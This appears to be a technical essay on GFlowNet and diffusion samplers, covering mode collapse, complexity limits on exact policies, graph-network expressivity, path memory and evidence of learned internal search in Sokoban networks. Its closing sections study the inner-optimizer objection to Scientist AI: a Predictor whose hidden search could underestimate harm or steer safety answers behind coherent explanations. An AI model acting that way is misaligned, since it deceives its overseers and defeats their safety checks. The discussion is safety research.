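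A few targets were much harder to learn than the rest. With 128 spins and 2,048 training samples, the chain accepted fewer than one proposal in 10,000 on about 5% of the random graphs, and these cases dominated the average performance. Miyamoto and colleagues expected these graphs to have an unusual arrangement of modes. To check, they measured how similar independent samples were to each other, but found no clear relationship with difficulty. A simple description of how spread out the modes are may therefore not predict how hard a target is for a network to learn.

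In other recent work on training diffusion samplers without true samples, Guo and colleagues developed a remedy for the collapse they had observed on the Ising model. Training moves towards the final target through a series of intermediate targets, each close to the current sampler. This reduces the influence of a few paths with very large weights. A typical step might replace each weight with its square root, so that a path with a million times the weight of another would count for only a thousand times as much.

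The method avoided the collapse on the 24 × 24 Ising lattice. It also did well on a 16 × 16 Potts lattice, where each cell has one of four states, and was much more accurate there than a standard MCMC chain. But in both lattices, every pair of neighbours has the same coupling, so at low temperature there are only a few modes, which are copies of each other with the states exchanged. An MCMC method that changes whole clusters of cells at once handles these lattices well, and Guo and colleagues used one to produce their reference samples. The experiments are good evidence that the method helps with wide valleys, but they don't test it on rugged targets.

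*Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (2025) uses a harder lattice, a two-dimensional spin glass with 16 × 16 spins at a temperature where local MCMC struggles. The exact answers were unknown, so the paper compares samplers by their effective sample size and their estimates of the free energy, −T · log Z. As explained earlier, neither measure detects a lost mode well. On this lattice, losing half the probability would change the estimate of log Z by less than 0.003 per spin.

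### What carries over to GFlowNets

These tests on coloring, satisfiability and spin glasses used autoregressive and diffusion samplers, not GFlowNets. The low-temperature Ising results described earlier did use the TB loss, but that target has only two modes. How far the other results apply to GFlowNets depends on why each sampler failed.

The collapse under variational training should carry over most directly to GFlowNets, because on-policy trajectory balance has the same average effect on the forward policy as variational training. Limits on what a network can represent also carry over, because changing the loss doesn't change which distributions it can express.

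Failures caused by too little data may not carry over to GFlowNets. Training on true samples uses only the arrangements in the dataset. The TB loss also uses each arrangement's reward, and a GFlowNet can keep generating and scoring new arrangements. It might therefore learn more than the coloring network did from its 100,000 samples, even with the same architecture.

The phase transition is harder to avoid. A GFlowNet that fills in variables in a given order has to compute the same conditional probabilities as an autoregressive sampler with that order, whichever loss it uses. But the backward policy determines the order, which gives GFlowNets some freedom. If it erases variables in random order, the correct forward policy has to fill them in in random order too, and on XORSAT it would face the lower limit of 0.56. A backward policy that repeatedly erases bits that appear in only one equation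 gives the better order. Training the backward policy might discover such an order, but not every problem is known to have one. On the coloring problem, Ciarella and colleagues tried starting with the nodes with the most neighbours, but this made no qualitative difference.

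## What would the exact policy have to compute?

A good construction order can make each step easier, but in any order a correct GFlowNet chooses its steps by comparing sums of rewards. If every object has only one construction path, the flow through a partial object is the total reward of everything it can still become, and the ratio of flows that gives the correct probability of a step from s to s′ becomes

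P_F(s′ | s) = (total reward of all completions of s′) / (total reward of all completions of s)

When objects can be built along several paths, the flow through a state is a weighted sum of the rewards of the objects that state can become, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The sum still has one term for each of those objects.

### A formula with five solutions

Suppose a sampler sets three true-or-false variables, and the target gives equal probability to every assignment that satisfies

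(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)

If x₁ is true, both conditions hold whatever the other variables are, which gives four solutions. If x₁ is false, x₂ and x₃ must both be true, which gives one. The correct policy therefore makes x₁ true with probability 4/5.

| Already chosen | Solutions if the next variable is true | Solutions if it is false | Correct probability of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 4/5 |
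| x₁ true | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ true, x₂ either way | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x₁ false | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ false, x₂ true | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing which steps can still lead to a solution isn't enough. A policy that chose evenly among those steps would never break a condition, but it would make x₁ false half of the time, so the only solution with x₁ false would have a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/5. If the formula had 50 variables and a condition (x₁ or xᵢ) for each i from 2 to 50, this policy would still produce the solution with x₁ false half of the time, although the correct probability is about one in 560 trillion.

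Setting the variables in a different order changes the probabilities, but computing them still requires counting solutions. A policy that sets x₂ first has to make it true with probability 3/5, because three of the five solutions have x₂ true.

### How an exact policy would count solutions

The counts in the table are easy to find by hand. An instance-conditioned sampler would instead receive an arbitrary formula as input and need the right probabilities for it. Anyone with such a sampler could use it to solve two famous problems.

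Rewards have to be positive, so let each solution have a reward of 1 and every other assignment a reward of 4⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of variables. All the non-solutions together then have a reward of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The procedure is:

1. Start with no variables set, and always take the more probable step. A step that leaves a solution has a flow of at least 1, and one that leaves none has a flow of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so this path reaches a solution if there is one.
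2. Check the finished assignment. If it doesn't satisfy the formula, the formula has no solution.
3. If it does, multiply the probabilities of the n steps. The result is 1/Z, and rounding Z down to a whole number gives the number of solutions.

In the example, the steps have probabilities close to 4/5, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is close to 1/5, so there are five solutions.

The procedure uses only n step probabilities. If the network could compute each one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, the whole procedure would also take polynomial time. It would determine whether a given formula has a solution (the satisfiability problem) and also count the solutions.

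Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question. Counting solutions appears to be harder. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that a fast way to count would also solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of NP. So if P ≠ NP, no policy that runs in polynomial time per step can be exact for every formula.

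### The assumptions as of December 2026

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, or that counting takes more than polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof "by man or machine" in his lifetime.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three variables in each condition, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. An internal Claude model found the paper's algorithm, which also counts the solutions, and the result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI published its own refutation at the same time, and a simpler one had appeared by late November, according to Cook's *An elementary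 refutation of ETH* (2026).

The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, as in 2^√n. With 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100 instead of 2^10,000, but it still eventually exceeds every polynomial. ETH can therefore no longer support an argument that exact policies need exponential time, but the argument from P ≠ NP is unaffected.

The new algorithms don't make exact policies practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's parameters, that its algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

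Another recent proof concerns Z, a sum that a GFlowNet might have to learn. Suppose a sampler assigns n workers to n jobs, and the reward of an assignment is the product of the scores of its worker–job pairs. Z is then the permanent of the table of scores. In November 2026, Anthropic proved that polynomial-size algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply, can't compute the permanent. But a neural network can also compare and round numbers. Fortnow points out in the same Computational Complexity post that ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones, so the proof doesn't settle how hard the permanent is for ordinary circuits.

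### The same limit in language models

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, made this argument about language models, which write one symbol at a time. A standard model does a polynomial amount of computation for each symbol, so it can't match a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities take longer to compute. More training data or training time would not help unless the number of parameters could grow faster than any polynomial. (This last claim needs a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because unlimited training could in principle find special weights for each input length.)

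Lin and colleagues also discuss two kinds of model that avoid the limit. An energy-based model gives each finished string a score, as a reward function does, but is hard to sample from. A latent-variable model first generates hidden symbols that help it choose the visible ones. It is easy to sample from, but computing the probability of a given string requires summing over all the hidden choices. A GFlowNet with many paths to each object resembles a latent-variable model, since the path is a hidden choice.

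The extra freedom matters when one order is much easier than another. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of documents that state the product of two large random primes and then the primes. A program can choose the primes, multiply them and write the document in polynomial time. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the product first and then factor it. If factoring is hard and the documents are long enough, the distribution of any such model is at least 0.99 away from the correct one, on a scale where the maximum distance is 1. A GFlowNet that could fill in the positions in any order would avoid this if its backward policy erased the product first, because it would then generate the primes before the product.

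A posterior can be hard to sample even when its prior is easy to sample and its likelihood is easy to compute. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a result of this form. If P ≠ NP, there is a polynomial-time language model and a polynomial-time yes-or-no test such that no polynomial-time language model can produce exactly the original model's outputs that pass the test, whatever probabilities it gives them. For example, the original model could write a random formula followed by a random assignment, and the test could check whether the assignment satisfies the formula. A new model that wrote only passing outputs would have to find a satisfying assignment for each formula it had just written.

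A transformer, the usual network for language models, faces a tighter limit within each step. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however large the problem. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, with realistic numerical precision, such a network can compute only what constant-depth circuits can. Writing out intermediate steps lets it compute more, as *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) notes. But a polynomial number of written steps still takes only polynomial time, which is not enough for exact counting if P ≠ NP.

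### What remains possible

Some sums with a huge number of terms are easy to compute. There are about 33 billion strings of 50 bits in which no two 1s are adjacent, but a program can count them with about 50 additions, because the number for each length is the sum of the numbers for the two previous lengths. A correct uniform sampler starts with a 0 about 62% of the time, and this probability can be computed from the same counts without listing any strings. Similar shortcuts exist whenever the variables interact in a chain or a tree. Raykov and Veiga say that the averages their method needs are also tractable for such targets, but may be as hard to compute as inference itself when all the variables interact.

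Most applications also don't need exactness. For the problem of workers and jobs, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda proved in 2004 that an MCMC method can approximate the permanent as closely as desired in polynomial time if no score is negative. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for computing it exactly.

For arbitrary formulas, however, even a rough approximation is unlikely to be possible in polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time sampler always stayed within total variation distance 1/2 of the target. Whenever a solution existed, the sampler would produce one about half the time, so twenty runs would all fail only about one time in a million. That would be a fast randomized method for satisfiability, which theorists consider about as unlikely as P = NP. The argument applies whatever order or hidden choices the sampler uses.

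These results concern the worst case, and the formulas that matter in practice may be easier. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Bhatt and colleagues' networks, for example, succeed on random 4-SAT.

The argument also doesn't apply to a single fixed formula. Complexity theory describes how the required computation grows over a family of problems, which is why *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) makes the model itself part of the input. With only one formula, someone could do the counting in advance and store the results in the network's weights. A sampler for the hidden 60-bit string described earlier needs to store only those 60 bits, even though they are hard to find.

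A formula with 50 variables has about 10^15 possible partial assignments, so a network can store the right probabilities only if few of the assignments matter or if the probabilities follow a pattern. Stored answers also don't help with a new formula, or with the new questions that Scientist AI's inference machine would have to answer.

### When a graph network can't distinguish two steps

Some networks fail even on targets whose sums are trivial. The limit on graph neural networks mentioned earlier, which leaves a parameterization residual, comes from how they update nodes. Each node starts with a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly updates using the lists of neighbouring nodes. Nodes that start with the same list and always receive the same updates end with the same list.

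For example, the corners and edges of a cube form a graph in which each of the eight nodes has three neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same numbers, they still match each other after any number of network layers. Suppose the next step links two opposite corners of either a face or the whole cube. Only the first choice creates triangles, so the resulting graphs are different and may have different rewards. But the network calculates the probability of a link from the numbers at its two ends, which are the same in both cases, so it has to make the two steps equally likely.

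In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva and colleagues prove this for construction graphs in which every state has one predecessor. If the network can't distinguish two possible links, but the total reward reachable after adding each one differs, no choice of weights gives the correct distribution. In their example, two such links lead to finished graphs with rewards of 4 and 8. The correct probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, but the network gives each graph 1/2.

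Da Silva and colleagues' remedy, the look-ahead GFlowNet, also gives the forward policy an embedding (a list of numbers that summarizes a graph) of each graph it could move to. A link added across a face of the cube joins two nodes that have two neighbours in common, while a link added through the centre joins two nodes that have none. A graph network can detect this difference in the resulting graphs, so the policy can give the two steps different probabilities. Da Silva and colleagues prove that look-ahead policies can represent every distribution that ordinary policies can, and some others.

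One experiment compared an ordinary GFlowNet with a look-ahead GFlowNet on four cases in which every node of an eight-node graph had three neighbours, and the two possible next graphs had rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary GFlowNet gave each next graph a probability of 1/2, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. The look-ahead GFlowNet learned the target distribution accurately.

Look-ahead takes extra computation, because the network has to process the graph that each possible link would produce, and a graph of 100 nodes has up to 4,950 possible links. It also fails if two different next graphs have the same embedding. And it only goes one step ahead. In the formula example, it would give the policy the next state, "x₁ true", but the network would still have to compute that this state has four solutions.

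### Giving the policy a memory

An ordinary forward policy depends only on the current partial object, not on the path that led to it. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) adds a memory that the network updates after every step and uses to choose the next one. The paper proves that the usual training conditions, including trajectory balance, still lead to the correct distribution.

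On graphs, the memory can record when each node gained its links, so the policy can distinguish nodes that gained them at different times even if their positions in the current graph are equivalent. In one test, an ordinary policy could only give two finished graphs equal probability. When the correct probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, its error was 0.4, while the policy with memory had almost no error.

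Memory can also help when the ordinary network could represent the target but learns it slowly. In another test, the sampler moved one or two places at a time along a line and could stop anywhere. Positions 2 and 20 had a thousand times the reward of any other. A correct policy often stops at position 2 but rarely at position 3. The ordinary network took about 100 times as many training iterations as the one with memory to learn different probabilities for these two positions.

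Memory also helped on standard benchmarks. On sequences of 32 symbols, it reduced the FCS, the measure of error on small groups of objects, from 0.243 to 0.055. For sets of 16 items chosen from 64, the FCS fell from 0.091 to 0.053. The gains were proportionally smaller on two DNA-binding tasks, where the FCS fell from 0.165 to 0.135 and from 0.175 to 0.130.

On the sequence tasks, the memory can't have added any information, because the network builds each sequence from left to right and the unfinished sequence already shows every earlier step. The memory must have made the correct policy easier to learn or represent. The rewards for the sets and 32-symbol sequences are sums of separate contributions from each item or position, so the flows have a simple formula. These benchmarks therefore don't test whether memory helps with sums that are hard to compute.

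Da Silva and colleagues also prove that if the backward policy doesn't use the memory, the exact forward policy doesn't depend on it either. The correct probabilities are then the same ratios of flows as before, and memory can only help the network approximate them. It could carry intermediate results from one step to the next, but when the sampler sets the first variable of a formula, there are no earlier steps to provide any. The probabilities for that first choice depend on the solutions to the whole formula, so unless the sampler can write out intermediate steps first, the network has to compute them in a single pass.

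## Does the network have to search internally?

If the right step probabilities for a new problem take a lot of computation, the network may have to do some of it while it runs. It might do something like a search, generating candidate objects, comparing them and revising them before it chooses a construction step. A chess engine searches with code that people can read, but the network's search would happen in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and no programmer would have written it.

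### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting internal search rests on three premises:

1. Training scores the sampler on problems it hasn't met before.
2. No cheap rule locates the modes of those problems.
3. Generating and revising candidates lowers the loss, so training strengthens any part of the network that does it.

A sampler for one fixed target solves the same problem every time it runs. The search happens during training and the weights store the results, so the network may not need to search when it runs.

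An instance-conditioned sampler receives new problems, but how new they are depends on the training set. In *GFlowNet-EM for learning compositional latent variable models* (2023), for example, the network takes a data point as input and learns to sample from the posterior for that data point. If training repeated the same thousand inputs, memorizing a thousand answers could lower the loss as much as searching would. Searching has an advantage only when new inputs keep arriving or when there are too many to memorize.

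Many problems that seem to require search can be solved without it. Gaussian elimination solves the XORSAT equations, for example. Belief propagation, which does well on much of random 4-SAT, updates an estimate for each variable without comparing complete candidate solutions. A network that learned a similar method would compute iteratively without searching.

Internal search doesn't help much on the hardest problems either. If P ≠ NP, the counting argument rules out every fast exact policy, including one that searches. Suppose each problem describes a hidden string that the network can recognize but not derive. A network that could check a million candidates before its first step would find a 60-bit string in about one in a trillion problems. It would find a 20-bit string about 95% of the time. Internal search is most useful in a middle range, where there is no shortcut but the network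 can check enough candidates to substantially raise its chance of success.

Whether search lowers the loss depends on the training paths. If a new formula has two distant groups of solutions and the sampler has found only one, its loss on its own paths can already be zero, as in the two-mode example, so searching for the other group would not lower it. A sampler that finds no solutions can also have almost no loss if it spreads its probability over the non-solutions and learns a tiny Z. On-policy training may therefore not push the network to search on the problems where search would help. Searching does lower the loss when the network trains on paths traced back from known solutions.

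Training also has to reach a search mechanism through small changes to the weights, so a partial version must already be somewhat useful. A partial version could plausibly help in a maze, where extending a route by one square is a small improvement. It is less likely to help with a formula where one failed candidate reveals little about the others.

### Places to put the computation

Even if a new problem requires extra computation, not all of it has to happen in one forward pass (a single run of the network that turns its input into probabilities for the next step).

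Some of the search can happen across construction steps. A policy with L layers that takes n steps performs up to nL layers of computation in sequence, or 600 for a 12-layer network that sets 50 variables. But the choice for the first variable, which depends on the whole formula, gets only 12 of those layers. Also, the last layer of an ordinary policy passes only the choice it has just made to the next step. For a true-or-false variable, that choice is one bit, and the network can't freely use it to store intermediate results because the variable has to be true with the probability set by the target distribution.

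Da Silva and colleagues add memory to the policy, which gives it more room for intermediate results. They compare this memory to that of a recurrent network. Even with memory, most GFlowNets can't undo a step, so the network could revise candidates held in its memory but not the part of the object it had already built.

A program outside the network can search too. It might draw 1,000 candidates, calculate their rewards, and keep one with probability proportional to its importance weight, R(x)/P(x). The 1,000 draws will almost certainly include a neglected mode if the network produces it once in a hundred samples, but have only about a one in a thousand chance of including it if the network produces it once in a million. The MCMC correction that Ciarella and colleagues used and the local search that Kim and colleagues used work similarly. People can inspect everything such a program compares,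 but every new problem then needs many reward evaluations, which amortization was supposed to avoid.

The network can also fail to do the search. On-policy training then tends to make it drop modes, while training on samples from the target tends to make it spread its probability widely because it can't identify the good objects.

### Written reasoning

Language models can do extra computation by writing out intermediate steps. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, used a GFlowNet loss to train models to do this. (This is a different group from the one that proved the coverage theorem.) Given a question x and its answer y, they treat the reasoning r that connects them as an unknown to be inferred. The reward for r is the probability that the original language model gives to the whole text:

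R(r) = p(x, r, y)

A GFlowNet with this reward samples from the posterior p(r | x, y), which favours reasoning r that is plausible given the question x and makes the answer y likely. In the reasoning tasks, the network receives only x as input, so it can also generate reasoning for new questions without supplied answers. The original model then generates an answer from the question and the reasoning.

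The loss was a version of subtrajectory balance. Training paths came from the current policy, a tempered copy of it and a replay buffer.

In one test, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, solved addition and subtraction problems. It had a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time, so it had to break 3 + 4 − 8 into 3 + 4 = 7 and 7 − 8 = −1. Training used 1,000 questions with answers and 50 worked demonstrations, all with three or four numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new questions.

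| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

PPO, which here maximized the reward instead of matching it, produced high-reward text that wasn't a valid use of the calculator. The GFlowNet did far better than the other methods on questions longer than any in training, though it still got most of them wrong.

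The arithmetic is serial computation but not search, since the model follows one procedure and doesn't compare alternatives. In another test, the model labelled sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. It wrote ten rationales for each sentence, and a majority vote over the resulting answers decided the label. With 10 labelled training examples, this method was right 71.4% of the time, against 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, by 89.7% to 87.7%. Unlike the arithmetic, this method compares candidates, but it does so outside the network.

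Written reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty, because the network still has to choose the first word of r in one forward pass. Hu and colleagues say that exploration remains an open problem, especially for more complex reasoning. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) added, in a conference presentation of the same work, that each model was specific to one task and that training was slower than supervised fine-tuning.

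### What is known about the inside of a GFlowNet

There is no direct evidence yet on whether a GFlowNet policy searches internally. The closest study, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025), describes the interpretability of GFlowNets as largely unexplored. It examines SynFlowNet, which builds molecules from purchasable ingredients using known chemical reactions. The version studied was rewarded for drug-likeness, a standard score that combines several chemical properties.

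The network represents each molecule internally as a list of 256 numbers. A S and colleagues trained linear probes on these lists for 32,054 molecules. A linear probe is a simple classifier or formula that predicts a property from a network's activations. The probes could predict properties such as size and polarity, but probes on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture gave almost the same results for every property, with a difference of at most 0.005 for drug-likeness. Most of this information therefore came from the way the network encodes atoms and bonds, not from training.

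The researchers also split the representations into 1,024 features and removed features one at a time. This showed which probes relied on which features, but not whether the policy used those features to choose its steps, because the experiment never generated new molecules with features removed. Nobody can run that test on the same network, because the trained weights no longer exist. The study did not test for planning or search.

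### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

The best evidence that training can produce internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have studied a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine layers of serial computation. It also keeps its internal state from one move to the next. Training rewards the network for solving levels but provides no simulator for trying out moves in advance.

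Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for evidence of each:

- **Forming plans.** At each square of the board, a linear probe read the network's activations and predicted which way a box would next leave that square, if at all. Another probe predicted how the player would next enter it. Both did far better than probes that read the board directly.
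- **Evaluating plans.** The decoded routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five moves in each of 1,000 games, its plans became better predictions of what it later did.
- **Acting on plans.** In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, they edited the activations to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the network then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts. Edits based on random probes worked in 28% to 34%. In 200 similar levels with two routes for a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, against 4% to 32%.

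The plans also appeared at about the same point in training as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. Its state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board. They identified 59 as path channels, in which a high value on a square means a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction. Small patterns of weights extend these paths one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another path take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

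To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information that the path channels had stored from earlier moves, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing stored information from the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The main findings held in four more networks trained from different starting points. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 also allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

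This is search in the sense used here, because the network generates, compares and revises partial routes before it moves. It also meets the premises of the argument, because the levels are new, have no known rule that takes little computation, and reward partial progress on a route.

### How far the Sokoban results transfer

Hu and colleagues point out that, for text, their GFlowNet loss is equivalent to the loss used in a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness. Training a conditional GFlowNet on fresh puzzles could therefore create similar pressure to learn search.

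But the DRC architecture suits the task unusually well. Its grid of activations matches the board, each move affects only nearby squares, and the repeated layers can keep extending a route. Most GFlowNet policies lack this recurrence. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simple version of Pac-Man, and cite earlier evidence of look-ahead in a chess network. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

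A Sokoban player also needs only one solution, whereas a sampler has to find many and weight them correctly. The mechanism that lets a strong path suppress a weaker one helps a player but would cause mode collapse in a sampler. The experiments are therefore good evidence that training can produce a search for one good answer, but much weaker evidence that it would produce one that covers a whole posterior.

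The search also does not replace what the network has learned in other ways. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing a DRC network the first board ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by only 4.7%.

### An experiment to tell search from memorization

A similar experiment on a GFlowNet could use random 4-SAT formulas with 20 variables and 180 constraints. These formulas have about nine solutions on average, and a computer can find all of a formula's solutions by checking about a million assignments, which makes it possible to calculate the exact step probabilities. Half of the training paths could lead to known solutions, so poor exploration wouldn't hide what the network can learn.

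The policy would be a recurrent network that can run its layers a variable number of times before each step. One copy would train on a single formula, another on a fixed set of 1,000 formulas, and a third on a new formula each time. All three would then be tested on formulas they had not seen, where a network that had only memorized answers would fail, however well it did in training.

Success on new formulas wouldn't be enough to show search, because the network might have learned something like belief propagation. Several further tests could separate the two:

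- **Extra passes.** Running the layers more often should help a searching network most on formulas where it has to reject many candidates. Extra passes should do little for a network that looks up stored answers, but they could also help belief propagation, so this test isn't decisive.
- **Complete candidates.** Some formulas have two groups of solutions that are nearly opposite to each other. Estimates for individual variables would then be close to 1/2, while a searching network should hold complete assignments from one group or the other. Probes could look for these, with an untrained network as a control, as in the SynFlowNet study.
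- **A changed constraint.** Adding a constraint that rules out one decoded candidate should make the network drop that candidate in later passes and move to another.
- **Editing a candidate.** Replacing one candidate in the activations with another should change the step probabilities in the way the new candidate predicts. If nothing changes, the probe has found information that the policy doesn't use.

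Passing all four tests would be strong evidence that the network searches internally. If it failed them but still sampled new formulas accurately, the premise that no rule taking little compute exists would be wrong for these formulas. If it sampled new formulas badly, the result would be hard to interpret, because a different architecture or longer training might have succeeded.

### Deliberation in Scientist AI

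The design for Scientist AI uses much of the extra computation to write explanations. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare a network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is fast but prone to bias and manipulation. They would give the system a variable amount of time to generate explanations, arguments and proofs before it gives a probability. They compare this to chains of thought and to the tree search that the Go program AlphaGo runs before each move.

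A GFlowNet could generate these explanations, with a reward for short ones that make the predicted probability less uncertain. Unlike an ordinary chain of thought, an explanation would also have to be coherent, as measured by the joint probability of its statements.

In the 2026 version, the Explainer does this job, so much of the search would happen in text that people can read. But Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a learned, amortized proposal model, so it has the same problem as any other sampler. It has to select which statements are worth proposing, and hidden search might help.

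### The inner-optimizer objection

An inner optimizer is a part of a trained network that searches for outputs that score well on an internal objective. That objective might match the training loss on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. A critic might argue that if hard inference problems favour networks that search, they also favour networks that contain an inner optimizer, whose objective could concern the outside world. A Predictor with such an objective might underestimate the harm of an action because the action would serve that objective.

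Bengio and colleagues discuss this objection in the 2026 paper. A perfectly trained Predictor would return the posterior, so an inner optimizer could not distort its answers. For an imperfect Predictor, they rely on their safety theorem, which applies whether the dangerous errors come from an inner optimizer or from ordinary approximation. They argue that few Predictors would make the many matching errors that serious harm requires, and that training does not directly favor those few. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

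The paper gives an example in which a harmful plan needs 100 wrong safety judgments for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20000. According to the paper, the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because an inner optimizer would be a single mechanism that could produce all 10,000 errors, so multiplying their probabilities would be little help in estimating how likely such an optimizer was.

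Even if dangerous Predictors are rare before training, that rarity also gives only limited protection. Planning circuits are presumably very rare in random networks too, but training produced them in Sokoban because they improved performance. The theorem allows for this by including the factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors. The main question is whether training that favours search would also favour search with a harmful aim. Bengio and colleagues expect it wouldn't, but acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate that factor or the initial share in practice. Experiments could show that dangerous Predictors are more common than claimed, but couldn't by themselves show that they are rare enough.

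The 2025 proposal also argues that the network never has enough computational capacity to do all its inference well, so any capacity used for a complicated plan would make its predictions worse somewhere else. This makes an elaborate hidden plan less likely, but the argument is weaker against a small change to a search mechanism that the network already needs for accurate prediction.

Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that an inner optimizer might produce coherent explanations while steering the answers to questions that matter for safety. They argue that its aims would either appear in the explanations, where people could find them, or cause a pattern of errors that raises the loss. Whether the errors raise the loss depends on how well training covers those questions.

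### Is search without preferences a safety concern?

One view is that searching over hypotheses is no more dangerous than any other calculation. A program that looks for solutions to a formula also generates and rejects candidates, and it has no goal for how anyone uses the result. A sampler would likewise compare theories by how well they explain a fixed dataset. A theory might describe a person who deceives others, but predicting deception isn't deceiving. On this view, more search should make the system safer, because it would find more of the explanations that predict harm.

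The opposing view is that the training loss doesn't show what criterion a learned search uses. The network might compare candidates by something that only resembles posterior probability, and the difference would be visible only on unfamiliar questions. The search machinery may also be reusable, since a network that has to predict what skilled planners will do needs some way to work out good plans. A hidden search would also weaken the case for written explanations, because they might not be what determined the answer.

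Both sides can agree that the type of question matters. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues warn that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of agents, because sampling high-probability plans might resemble maximizing a reward. The same search would then be used to choose actions instead of explanations.

The disagreement is mostly about whether the candidates' effects on the world influence which one the search selects. Finding a search mechanism inside a sampler wouldn't settle this, because researchers would also have to identify what determines the selection. They could, for instance, edit the predicted consequences of releasing an answer while leaving the evidence for it unchanged. If the probabilities changed, the search would be responding to something other than the evidence.

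Even a search with no preferences about the world could cause harm if it discards theories that take a lot of computation to evaluate, or stops once it has found one good explanation. The guardrail could then miss a danger, just as it would after ordinary mode collapse.
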